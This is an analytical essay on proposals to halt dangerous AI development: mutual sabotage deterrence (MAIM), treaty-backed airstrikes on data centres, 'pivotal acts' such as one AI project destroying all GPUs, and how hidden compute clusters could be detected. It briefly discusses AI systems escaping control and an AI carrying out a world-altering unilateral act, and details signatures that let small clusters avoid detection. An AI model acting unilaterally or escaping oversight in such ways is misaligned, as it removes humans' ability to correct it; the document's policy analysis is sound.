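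So far there is little evidence that MAIM describes how states behave. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (David Abecassis, 2025) asks why nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage against AI progress beyond export controls. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, early 2026) found that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and most reports described Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest. Defenders of MAIM can answer that no project has come close enough to provoke an attack, but that answer gets weaker as AI does more of the research at the leading companies.

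### From espionage to missiles

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes five steps that a worried state might take:

1. Espionage: intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage: bribed or blackmailed insiders tamper with model weights, training data or chip factories, or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints. The authors compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.
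3. Overt cyberattack: hackers go after a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station, and no longer try to hide the damage.
4. Kinetic strike: the state attacks the data centre physically. The authors think this will probably be unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities: the state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper calls attacks on AI projects "maiming attacks". Starting with mild measures gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker show that it is serious. The attacker can also find out whether these measures work before trying harsher ones.

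*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, adds grimmer options, including assassinating leading AI researchers. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continental US. Delaney considers the more extreme measures much less likely.

Attacking the power supply may achieve less than the list suggests. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) studies how US authorities could cut electricity to an AI system that had escaped control. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A foreign attacker would therefore have to disable the backup as well, or choose another target such as the cooling.

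*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, also recommends that governments make the standoff safer. They should tell each other which kinds of project would provoke which response. They should build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and avoid protecting them in ways that a rival could interpret as preparation to race. They should also keep their own means of sabotage ready, because a threat they could not carry out would not deter a rival.

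Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. The authors hope that AI inspectors will eventually be able to check a site without revealing its owner's secrets.

Delaney suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see into each other's projects and sabotage them without missiles. An AI company could in principle keep out terrorists but not a major intelligence service, though it would be hard to stay at that level of security deliberately.

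### A payoff example

The numbers in this example are invented. State A suspects that state B is building superintelligence. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will succeed unless somebody stops it. The present balance of power is worth 100 points to A, winning the race is worth 150, and a victory for B or a catastrophe is worth 0. A has three options:

- Hold back: A keeps its 100 points if B's project is harmless and gets 0 if it is dangerous.
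- Sabotage: an attack stops a dangerous project 70% of the time. Retaliation costs A 20 points, whether or not the project was dangerous.
- Race in secret: if B's project is harmless, A gets 150 points if its own project stays hidden and 80 if B finds and stops it. If B's project is dangerous, A gets 75 points if it stays hidden, for an even chance of winning, and 0 if B stops it.

The expected values are:

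hold back = 100 − 100p

sabotage = 80 − 30p

race in secret, if B stops 90% of secret projects = 87 − 79.5p

race in secret, if B stops 50% of secret projects = 115 − 77.5p

| A's estimate of p | Hold back | Sabotage | Race in secret (B stops 90%) | Race in secret (B stops 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 77 | 79 | 107 |
| 30% | 70 | 71 | 63 | 92 |
| 50% | 50 | 65 | 47 | 76 |
| 80% | 20 | 56 | 23 | 53 |

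If B stops 90% of secret projects, A does best to hold back when p is below about 29% and to sabotage when p is higher. If B stops only half, A does best to race in secret until p reaches about 74%. A state is therefore tempted to cheat when it thinks its rival's spies are ineffective.

Uncertainty about B's progress makes A attack harmless projects. At p = 30%, sabotage is slightly better than holding back, even though B's project is harmless in seven cases out of ten. If inspectors could tell A the truth, A would attack only the dangerous projects, and its expected value would rise from 71 to:

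0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 100 = 85

B would gain as well, because A would leave its harmless projects alone. This is the main argument for transparency between rivals.

The expected loss from retaliation matters just as much. If A had to use missiles and expected to lose 50 points instead of 20, it would attack only if p was above 71%. If it expected to lose more than 70 points, it would never attack.

B also has to decide whether the threat is worth heeding. Suppose B puts the same values on the outcomes, loses 20 points if A wrecks its project, and is certain that A will attack. Racing is then worth:

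0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 80 = 101

Holding back is worth 100 to B, slightly less than racing, so B races anyway. If sabotage worked 80% of the time, racing would be worth only 94 and B would hold back. Even a completely sincere threat of sabotage can therefore fail to deter a rival if the sabotage isn't reliable enough.

### Unclear red lines

Much of the criticism concerns the red line, the point at which a state would attack. According to MIRI's essay, the rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to communicate the line and monitor it. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is the last possible moment to react. Automation also increases gradually, so a developer could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth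 a war. An earlier line could be based on a model's capabilities, but developers can't reliably predict whether a model will cross a capability threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If it were faster, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier line.

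A red line can deter even if it is vague. As another example, Delaney notes that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. This argument is weaker for gradual progress, because a blackout or a jet in foreign airspace is a distinct event, whereas AI may do slightly more of a company's research every month. Domestic law could make the line clearer. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US, for example, would in effect ban fully automated AI research, so foreign governments would at least know where Washington drew its own line.

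### Whether sabotage does more than delay

MIRI's essay also questions whether the threat is credible. Deterrence by denial convinces a rival that its attempt will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that even success will leave it worse off. Maiming attacks are mainly a form of denial, so they have to work nearly every time. But developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy, an operator can cut the power before malicious software reaches every machine, and missiles would have to hit enough of the hardware to matter.

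Abecassis has some evidence from two tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis as rival governments. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress, only more slowly. He had not yet seen sabotage or even military strikes halt AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and the results also depend on what the games' designers assume about sabotage.

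Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a related criticism. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even Colossus 2 has less than a tenth as much compute as the five biggest American owners combined. An attacker could interrupt a training run by hitting one site, but the developer could move the work elsewhere. The three also pointed out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try.

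Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage has to divert money from research to protection. If rivals reserve their harshest threats for an intelligence recursion, developers have a reason to choose safer methods. A state that continues despite repeated attacks also reveals its intentions, and the others "could then justifiably consider sober next steps."

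This reply mostly concedes the point. A delay could still be valuable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, though it too expects deterrence to slow progress rather than stop it for good. But if sabotage only delays a determined rival, the outcome depends on those "sober next steps", which Hendrycks and Khoja don't describe. If they mean attacks on targets unrelated to AI, MAIM becomes deterrence by punishment, with a much higher risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

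### Acting on bad intelligence

The payoff example gives A a single number for the danger, but a real government would have to estimate it from scraps of intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by the guest author Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons to expect mistakes:

- Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025.
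- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it.
- Spies would have to watch many companies, some of them with several sites.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, and a state can use what it learns to catch up.

In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the US sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages a project that turns out to be a national cloud service, and China retaliates. The opposite mistake would be to overlook a new kind of model until it was too late. Each side would also have a reason to attack first, because it would know that the other might attack on suspicion. The RAND authors feared that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

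Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM, which is meant to reduce them through inspections and gradual escalation. They are right that governments would be suspicious without MAIM, and the example shows how much inspections could help both sides. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both Arnold's criticism and this reply.)

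But it isn't clear how states would get the inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of maiming gives a state leverage to demand them. MIRI's essay points out that this is circular, because the threat isn't credible unless the state can already see what it is threatening to punish. The threat also gives rivals a reason to hide their projects. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a heavily protected project whose owner refuses to negotiate as confirmation of hostile intent, but a peaceful developer that feared sabotage would want protection too. The critics therefore have the stronger argument on observability.

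### Self-defence or coercion

The RAND critique also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Self-defence may justify coercion, but the target still hasn't consented. The justification depends on what the target is doing. It is strong against a government that openly seeks to dominate the world with AI, and much weaker against a company that trains a large model to sell coding tools, even if the model could later speed up AI research.

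Unlike American export controls, MAIM has a kind of reciprocity, because each side leaves its own projects open to attack. But the US would give up a lead that it might turn into dominance, while Russia, with its weak AI industry, would give up very little. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country like Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

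### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The broadest criticism comes from *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS. They list what made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and trace it to an attacker. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to strike back, and they would almost certainly reach their targets. Nuclear weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find that AI lacks most of these features and that the rest are doubtful.

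They also doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. A rival might steal the model, stay close behind or protect its nuclear weapons well enough to keep its deterrent. Even a government that feared domination might not attack, because the attack could lead to nuclear war. In 2018 the US said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders could reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

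Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are the wrong standards for MAIM. It relies on pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't require any state to be able to retaliate after a first strike. It doesn't need attribution either, because a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

The point about retaliation succeeds, but the point about attribution succeeds only in part. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line, and the rival can't learn from an untraceable attack whose line it crossed.

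They don't have a good answer to the danger of nuclear war. Their example of successful ambiguity is the American threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, but that threat could protect data centres as well as the power grid. In the payoff example, A would then lose more than 70 points from retaliation, so it would never attack. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of MAIM accepts that threatening all-out retaliation would be a plausible, though destabilising, way to escape the standoff.

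### Attempts to test the theory

Later work has used game theory to examine whether such a standoff could be stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts with nuclear weapons. In its model, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the cost of acting. With invented values of 1,000 for D and 5 for I, a strike with a 90% chance of disarming the enemy is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 117. If the chance is only 10%, the prize has to exceed 9,050. Secure retaliatory forces lower π, which makes it sensible to wait.

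The paper argues that waiting is much more dangerous in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If the leader succeeds, the follower is too weak to retaliate, and if the leader loses control of its AI, the follower suffers the catastrophe too. This supports the argument by Hendrycks and his co-authors about why a state might act early, but it also means that the fear of retaliation that kept the Cold War stable is missing.

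RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the US and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Cooperation produces the highest economic growth, yet in a single round the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable, even though repetition can help players cooperate in the textbook version of the game. The model gives some support to the prediction that rivals will sabotage each other, but less to the hope that the threat alone will prevent conflict.

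Delaney tried to estimate how likely MAIM is in practice, taking China as the attacker and the US as the leader. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone had superintelligence. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, there is a 60% chance that the US would back down rather than risk a world war:

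0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 25%

Delaney presents this as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. But the second step already includes the six-month delay, so the figures give a 42% chance of the delay and a 25% chance that the US also backs down. All three estimates are personal judgements, and they are hard to separate, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the US to fight back.

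Researchers still disagree widely about the risk of preventive conflict. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which studies American restraint as an alternative, places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of estimates and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

### Protecting data centres instead

In 2026 RAND researchers proposed two alternatives to MAIM. Mazarr suggests that the US and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The US would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and make society more resilient to cyberattacks and other AI-enabled harm. It would hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more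 resilient without slowing it down.

Hendrycks and his co-authors advise leaving large data centres exposed, but Mazarr argues that protecting them comes closer to the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's confidence that its forces would survive an attack.

The disagreement is largely about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with some fields well ahead of others, so that no single moment gives one country complete control. In that case, leaving data centres exposed invites an attack for little benefit. But if recursive self-improvement produces a sudden leap, well-protected data centres could leave a rival unable to stop it without a major war. Mazarr concedes that leaders might act on a fear of sudden defeat even if it was mistaken.

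Protecting AI projects from attack also does little to help when a developer is losing control of its own AI. States would find it hard to keep a promise not to attack foreign AI projects in that situation, and a dispersed, well-defended system would be harder for outsiders to shut down.

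## The case for disabling clusters by force

Under MAIM, each state decides alone when a rival's project has become too dangerous. Critics often confuse two other ideas that involve destroying AI hardware, because both come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He wants governments to ban large training runs by treaty and to bomb the data centre of any state that defies the ban. He also made "burn all GPUs" the standard example of a pivotal act, in which one AI project disables everybody else's chips. Under the treaty, governments would publish limits and enforce them with ordinary air forces. A project could carry out the pivotal act without anyone's permission, but it would need an AI capable of engineering that no human can do.

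### The call for airstrikes

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky answered in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, so he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and keep lowering the limit on training compute as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

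The essay also asked nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. According to Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the likelihood that his own policy would start a nuclear war. He later clarified that he had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He meant that states should destroy a data centre that might kill everyone, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The correction is fair about the means he proposed, but the essay ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, so the headline roughly matched his priorities.

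In 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its third part is about what to do, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky told the New York Times he would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down.

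*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) admits that a treaty of this kind relies on force, but calls for the force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", unlike an attack by an angry individual. A tow-away sign works this way, because drivers who know the rule can park elsewhere, and most do.

### The premises and who rejects them

The argument for treaty-backed strikes has five premises:

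1. A large enough training run could produce an AI that kills everyone, wherever on Earth it takes place.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which run that will be, so the limit has to be low.
3. A ban fails if even one capable state can ignore it.
4. Some states would defy sanctions, but few would spend billions on a data centre that they expected to lose. The others would therefore rarely have to carry out the threat.
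5. When the threat fails to deter, the risk of war is a lesser evil than the training run.

People who think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction reject premise 1, so the other four hardly matter to them. According to Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence because some companies are trying to build it, AI could automate AI research, and no law of physics forbids it. These reasons support the claim that somebody will build superintelligence. The claim that it will kill anyone also depends on current training methods being unable to reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend. Experts disagree about how dangerous this is. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came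 to outperform people at every task.

Supporters of capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, have to reject premise 2. They think developers can test a model during training and stop in time.

Fewer people dispute premise 3. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China both stopped but did not enforce a halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. But a critic can accept this and still conclude that there should be no ban, because if no government is willing to bomb a data centre in a country like Russia, a treaty would restrain only the most scrupulous developers, who may also be the most careful.

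There are several reasons to doubt Premise 4. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted years of sanctions and built nuclear weapons anyway. A reader commenting on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* disputes that state force is predictable, arguing that a state that stays in power by suppressing trust also uses violence unpredictably. Threats also don't deter anyone who expects to stay hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden clusters is the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less compute.

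Premise 5 depends on numbers that nobody knows. In the comments on the TIME essay, one reader put the risk of ruin at about 1% and said that most people would consider Yudkowsky's proposals deranged at that level. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is still 80 million. A rough calculation shows what else matters. Let p be the chance that a particular cluster would cause extinction, s the chance that a strike prevents this instead of merely delaying it, and q the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war. If such a war would kill two billion people, then on average:

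deaths prevented = 8 billion × p × s

deaths caused = 2 billion × q

Suppose q is 5%, so that the strike causes 100 million deaths on average. If p is 10% and the strike is certain to work, it prevents 800 million deaths on average. If p is 1%, it prevents only 80 million and does more harm than good. It also does more harm than good if p is 10% but the strike has only a one-in-ten chance of doing more than delay the project. Anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will favour the strike at much lower probabilities.

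Here, p is the risk from one cluster, which may be far below the risk from AI development as a whole. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the MIRI draft's cap, and none had caused human extinction. The first state to break the treaty might therefore do so with a run that was almost certainly harmless. A strike on that cluster would be very hard to justify by the danger of that run alone. Supporters would have to argue that the strike was needed to preserve a rule that stops later, more dangerous runs, and they would have to persuade a government that was risking nuclear retaliation.

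Another of the essay's commenters objects to the ban itself, arguing that if only advanced AI can stop people from dying of old age, a thirty-year ban would mean 1.9 to 3.8 billion more deaths. This assumes both that AI would end ageing soon and that nothing else could, but it shows that some opponents would reject the treaty even if enforcing it had no drawbacks.

### What the MIRI draft would permit

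MIRI's draft treaty, which caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and puts most AI chips under inspection, is the most detailed attempt to turn this argument into law. When one member files a complaint against another, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to answer it. If the answer doesn't satisfy the accuser, the treaty's Executive Council, initially the US and China, can order an inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. If the council acted at once, an innocent and cooperative government could let inspectors in within about a week of the complaint.

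The draft calls the use of force a "Protective Action". A member may take one if it has credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's rules, or is about to. It may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. Several conditions apply:

- Except in an emergency, the attacker must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
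- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- The attacker may not use the action to take territory or resources or to change a government.
- It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, or once the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips. It must also stop if it decides for itself that the threat is over.
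- Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action.

Most treaties leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues state them explicitly because they think clear consequences deter better, and because written conditions make abuse harder. The draft also adds intermediate steps between tracking chips and bombing them, which the TIME essay did not mention.

The requirement to gather chips into declared sites also has a military purpose. According to the draft's commentary, consolidated chips are easier to watch and to disable. Having fewer sites would also partly answer RAND's objection to MAIM that there are too many targets to hit. But a state that never joined would have no reason to consolidate its chips and make them easier to bomb.

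A member can leave with 12 months' notice. Before it leaves, it must hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other states may still attack it afterwards if they have evidence that it is building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also mention ways to make leaving harder without military attacks. The US and China could install off-switches in each other's clusters, or members could keep important hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it.

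Some of these safeguards are weaker than they look. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. That presumption would cover a university that trained a model with slightly more than 10²² FLOP without permission, even though bombing it would be disproportionate. The review after a strike also favours the US and China, because the council acts only by consensus and each of them could block a finding against itself, while a smaller member could not. The promise not to retaliate binds only members of the treaty, and the most likely targets are states that never joined or have left.

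The draft cites three precedents: the Stuxnet worm, the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show a measure is feasible, not that it will work. These three show even less about strikes on a great power, because neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### One project burning everyone's GPUs

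Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, explains why he thought a pivotal act was necessary. He expects that about two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If a careful company builds a very powerful AI and keeps it under control, but uses it only for harmless work, he argues that one of the others will build a dangerous system anyway.

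The careful company must therefore use its AI to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky's example is burning all GPUs, though he says he doesn't advocate this. The example stands in for a somewhat milder act that he doesn't name, because he thinks every act that would work is too far outside acceptable politics to propose openly. He calls it "a mild overestimate" of the power the real act would take.

In Yudkowsky's version, the AI would design nanomachines (machines on the scale of molecules) and release them to hunt down GPUs all over the world. It couldn't practise, because people would notice the failed attempts. Its makers would have trained it in safe conditions, and would have to trust it to behave equally well in a new situation where it had the power to kill everyone. Because this is so hard, Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could carry out a task like this with less than a 50% chance of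 killing more than a billion people.

He also argues that no weaker act would do. If a harmless AI could stop all dangerous projects, people could probably stop them without AI. People can't, because the developers are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop. But *AGI Ruin* allows for one alternative, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. The TIME essay asked for something close to this a year later, and the MIRI draft also covers software by restricting research.

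Burning the GPUs would not be enough for long if the chip factories survived. Scher and colleagues think that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if it lost both its chips and the supply chain behind them. Even that would only delay advanced AI. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes the use of the term for anything that causes a delay of a few years, since the original definition, from 2015, required a large positive difference a billion years later. In the comments, a defender of the idea replies that a delay can count if a second plan makes good use of the time. One possible plan, from the original definition, is to copy human researchers into computers, where they could spend decades or centuries working out how to make AI safe.

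### Critch's objection

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he imagines a company that plans to shut down its rivals by hacking them, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flooding the public with propaganda or making threats. It has to hire people willing to do this. Some of them leave and talk, and rival companies learn that they are targets. Those companies fear for their property and physical safety, so they hurry to finish first and take more risks. Inside the company, staff come to distrust each other and feel pressure to act before somebody stops them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the company's chief executive would wonder whether one of these employees might walk out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company.

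Critch wrote mainly about rival companies, but his case looks stronger if governments would also sabotage such a project, as supporters of MAIM expect. A company that openly planned to burn everyone's GPUs would be an obvious target.

Critch agrees that someone has to stop unsafe projects, but he sees no reason it must be an AI company. Long before a company could carry out a pivotal act, he argues, it could show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and those outsiders could help regulate the technology. The American safety accord of September 2026, which followed the companies' own disclosures, partly supports him, but it was voluntary and did nothing about developers in other countries.

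Critch also thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines many states and companies each building part of an "AI immune system", a network of such devices that would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. No single institution would control the whole change, so none would have to plan it alone and frighten the others.

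In the comments, Yudkowsky asks who would run this network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He says he chose the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan seems gentler only because it is vague. Another commenter points out that such a device might amount to a missile with a small explosive charge, and asks whether the system would fire one into China or Russia on a false alarm. *AGI Ruin* argues that plans involving no force might improve the world but would not stop the last reckless company, or an open-source group a year later.

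Yudkowsky is right that spreading the work among many institutions doesn't remove the need for surveillance and violence. But he complains about vagueness while being vague himself, since he doesn't say what milder act "burn all GPUs" stands for. He also doesn't answer the point that a company planning to use force gives every other project a reason to become more reckless, even if only force can stop the last reckless project. Critch claims that a shared process would be safer and more practical than a single act, but he doesn't claim that it will succeed.

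Other critics think it is a mistake to look for one decisive act. A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* compares AI to a nuclear power station. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but engineers mostly make reactors safe with many layers of protection. The defender of pivotal acts correctly replies that you can't tell from general rules about complex systems whether a particular case is an exception, but this doesn't show that AI is one.

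### Who decides, on what warning, and whom it binds

| | Treaty-backed strike | Pivotal act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Any government in the treaty, subject to later review | The leaders of one AI project |
| Warning | Published limits, then normally questions, inspections and sanctions | Probably none |
| Whom it binds | Every state, including the attacker and states that never joined | Every other project |
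| What it destroys | The hardware behind one suspected violation | Potentially all the world's AI chips |

The most important difference between a treaty-backed threat and a pivotal act is warning. A treaty-backed threat works only if potential violators know about it in time to avoid the strike. A pivotal act works best as a surprise, since rivals who knew it was coming could protect their hardware or attack first. It therefore can't deter anyone, because rivals won't change course to avoid a plan they don't know about. If the plan leaks, it causes the race that Critch describes.

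The two ideas also differ in who can respond if somebody misjudges the danger. If a government bombs a harmless data centre, it destroys one site and may kill people or start a war, but other governments can still call for it to stop. If a project wrongly destroys the world's GPUs, no rival can correct it, and perhaps nobody can if the project has also misjudged its own AI.

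## Whether hidden clusters can be found

A government can't inspect or bomb a cluster without knowing where it is. People's views on how far to go in controlling compute therefore depend partly on how easily they think outsiders can find an undeclared cluster.

If officials can compile their own list of large clusters and compare it with what developers report, a reporting law may be enough for many purposes. If they can't, the register covers only honest owners. That gives supporters of export controls more reason to want tracking in every chip, and supporters of a treaty more reason to want off-switches. Under MAIM, a state that can't see its rival's projects may sabotage harmless ones by mistake. The difficulty of finding clusters can also persuade people to give up on control. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, favor protecting potential victims instead, partly because nonproliferation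 is hard to enforce.

### Three tasks for an enforcer

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, tried to work out how small a cluster can get before enforcement stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks:

1. Preventing escape: chips at monitored sites must not do forbidden work.
2. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition: new chips must go to monitored sites.
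3. Detecting hidden capacity: somebody must find the existing chips that owners have not declared.

They argue that monitored sites would stay manageable even as a violation needs less compute, because inspectors watch every chip there and the operator can, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole building. Tracking new chips would also stay manageable, because they come from so few factories that governments could halt production if tracking failed. A secret factory for advanced chips is infeasible today. If one became possible, it would still be easier to find than the small clusters that inspectors would by then be looking for.

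Detecting hidden capacity is the first task to fail, because smaller clusters give off fewer signs and fit in more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements by task and found that the proposals concentrate on preventing escape. A regime that prevents escape well but can't find hidden sites monitors only the compute that owners choose to disclose.

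### What a cluster looks like from outside

Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building that small stands out.

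A cluster of 1,000 H100s can be cooled with air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence for the 10-megawatt floor is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence that nobody could find a small site, and the fact that the program found the large ones doesn't show that it would find a disguised one.

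Some data centres above the floor are also hard to spot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI has still found such sites, partly because Amazon's buildings look alike. It expects the design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

Electricity use is less distinctive than cooling. A utility can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A 100-kilowatt cluster uses about as much power as any of millions of American businesses. Searching electricity records also requires the utility's cooperation, and doesn't work if the owner generates power on site. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be near the cluster, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

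Even a perfect list of data centres would not show which of them contain AI chips. Over 80% of data-centre power in 2024 went to work other than AI, according to figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Investigators can also start from sales. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these figures as chips, but ChinaTalk gives Epoch AI's world total in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.

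Most of that mixture is probably innocent. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, national laboratories, and businesses that run their own models. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

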